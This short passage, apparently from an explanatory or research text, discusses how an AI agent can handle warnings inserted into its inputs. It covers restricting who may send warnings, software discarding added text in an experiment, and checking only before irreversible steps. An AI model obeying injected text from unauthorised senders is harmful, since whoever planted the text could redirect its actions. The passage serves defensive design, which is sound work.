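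Limiting who can send warnings therefore helps, as the software did in Xiao's 12 unusable pairs by discarding the added text. The agent can also check only before steps that it cannot undo. If an action is easy to reverse and the loss from ignoring a genuine warning would be only 0.02, carrying on is never worse than checking. The agent can then do the work and mention the warning in its report.
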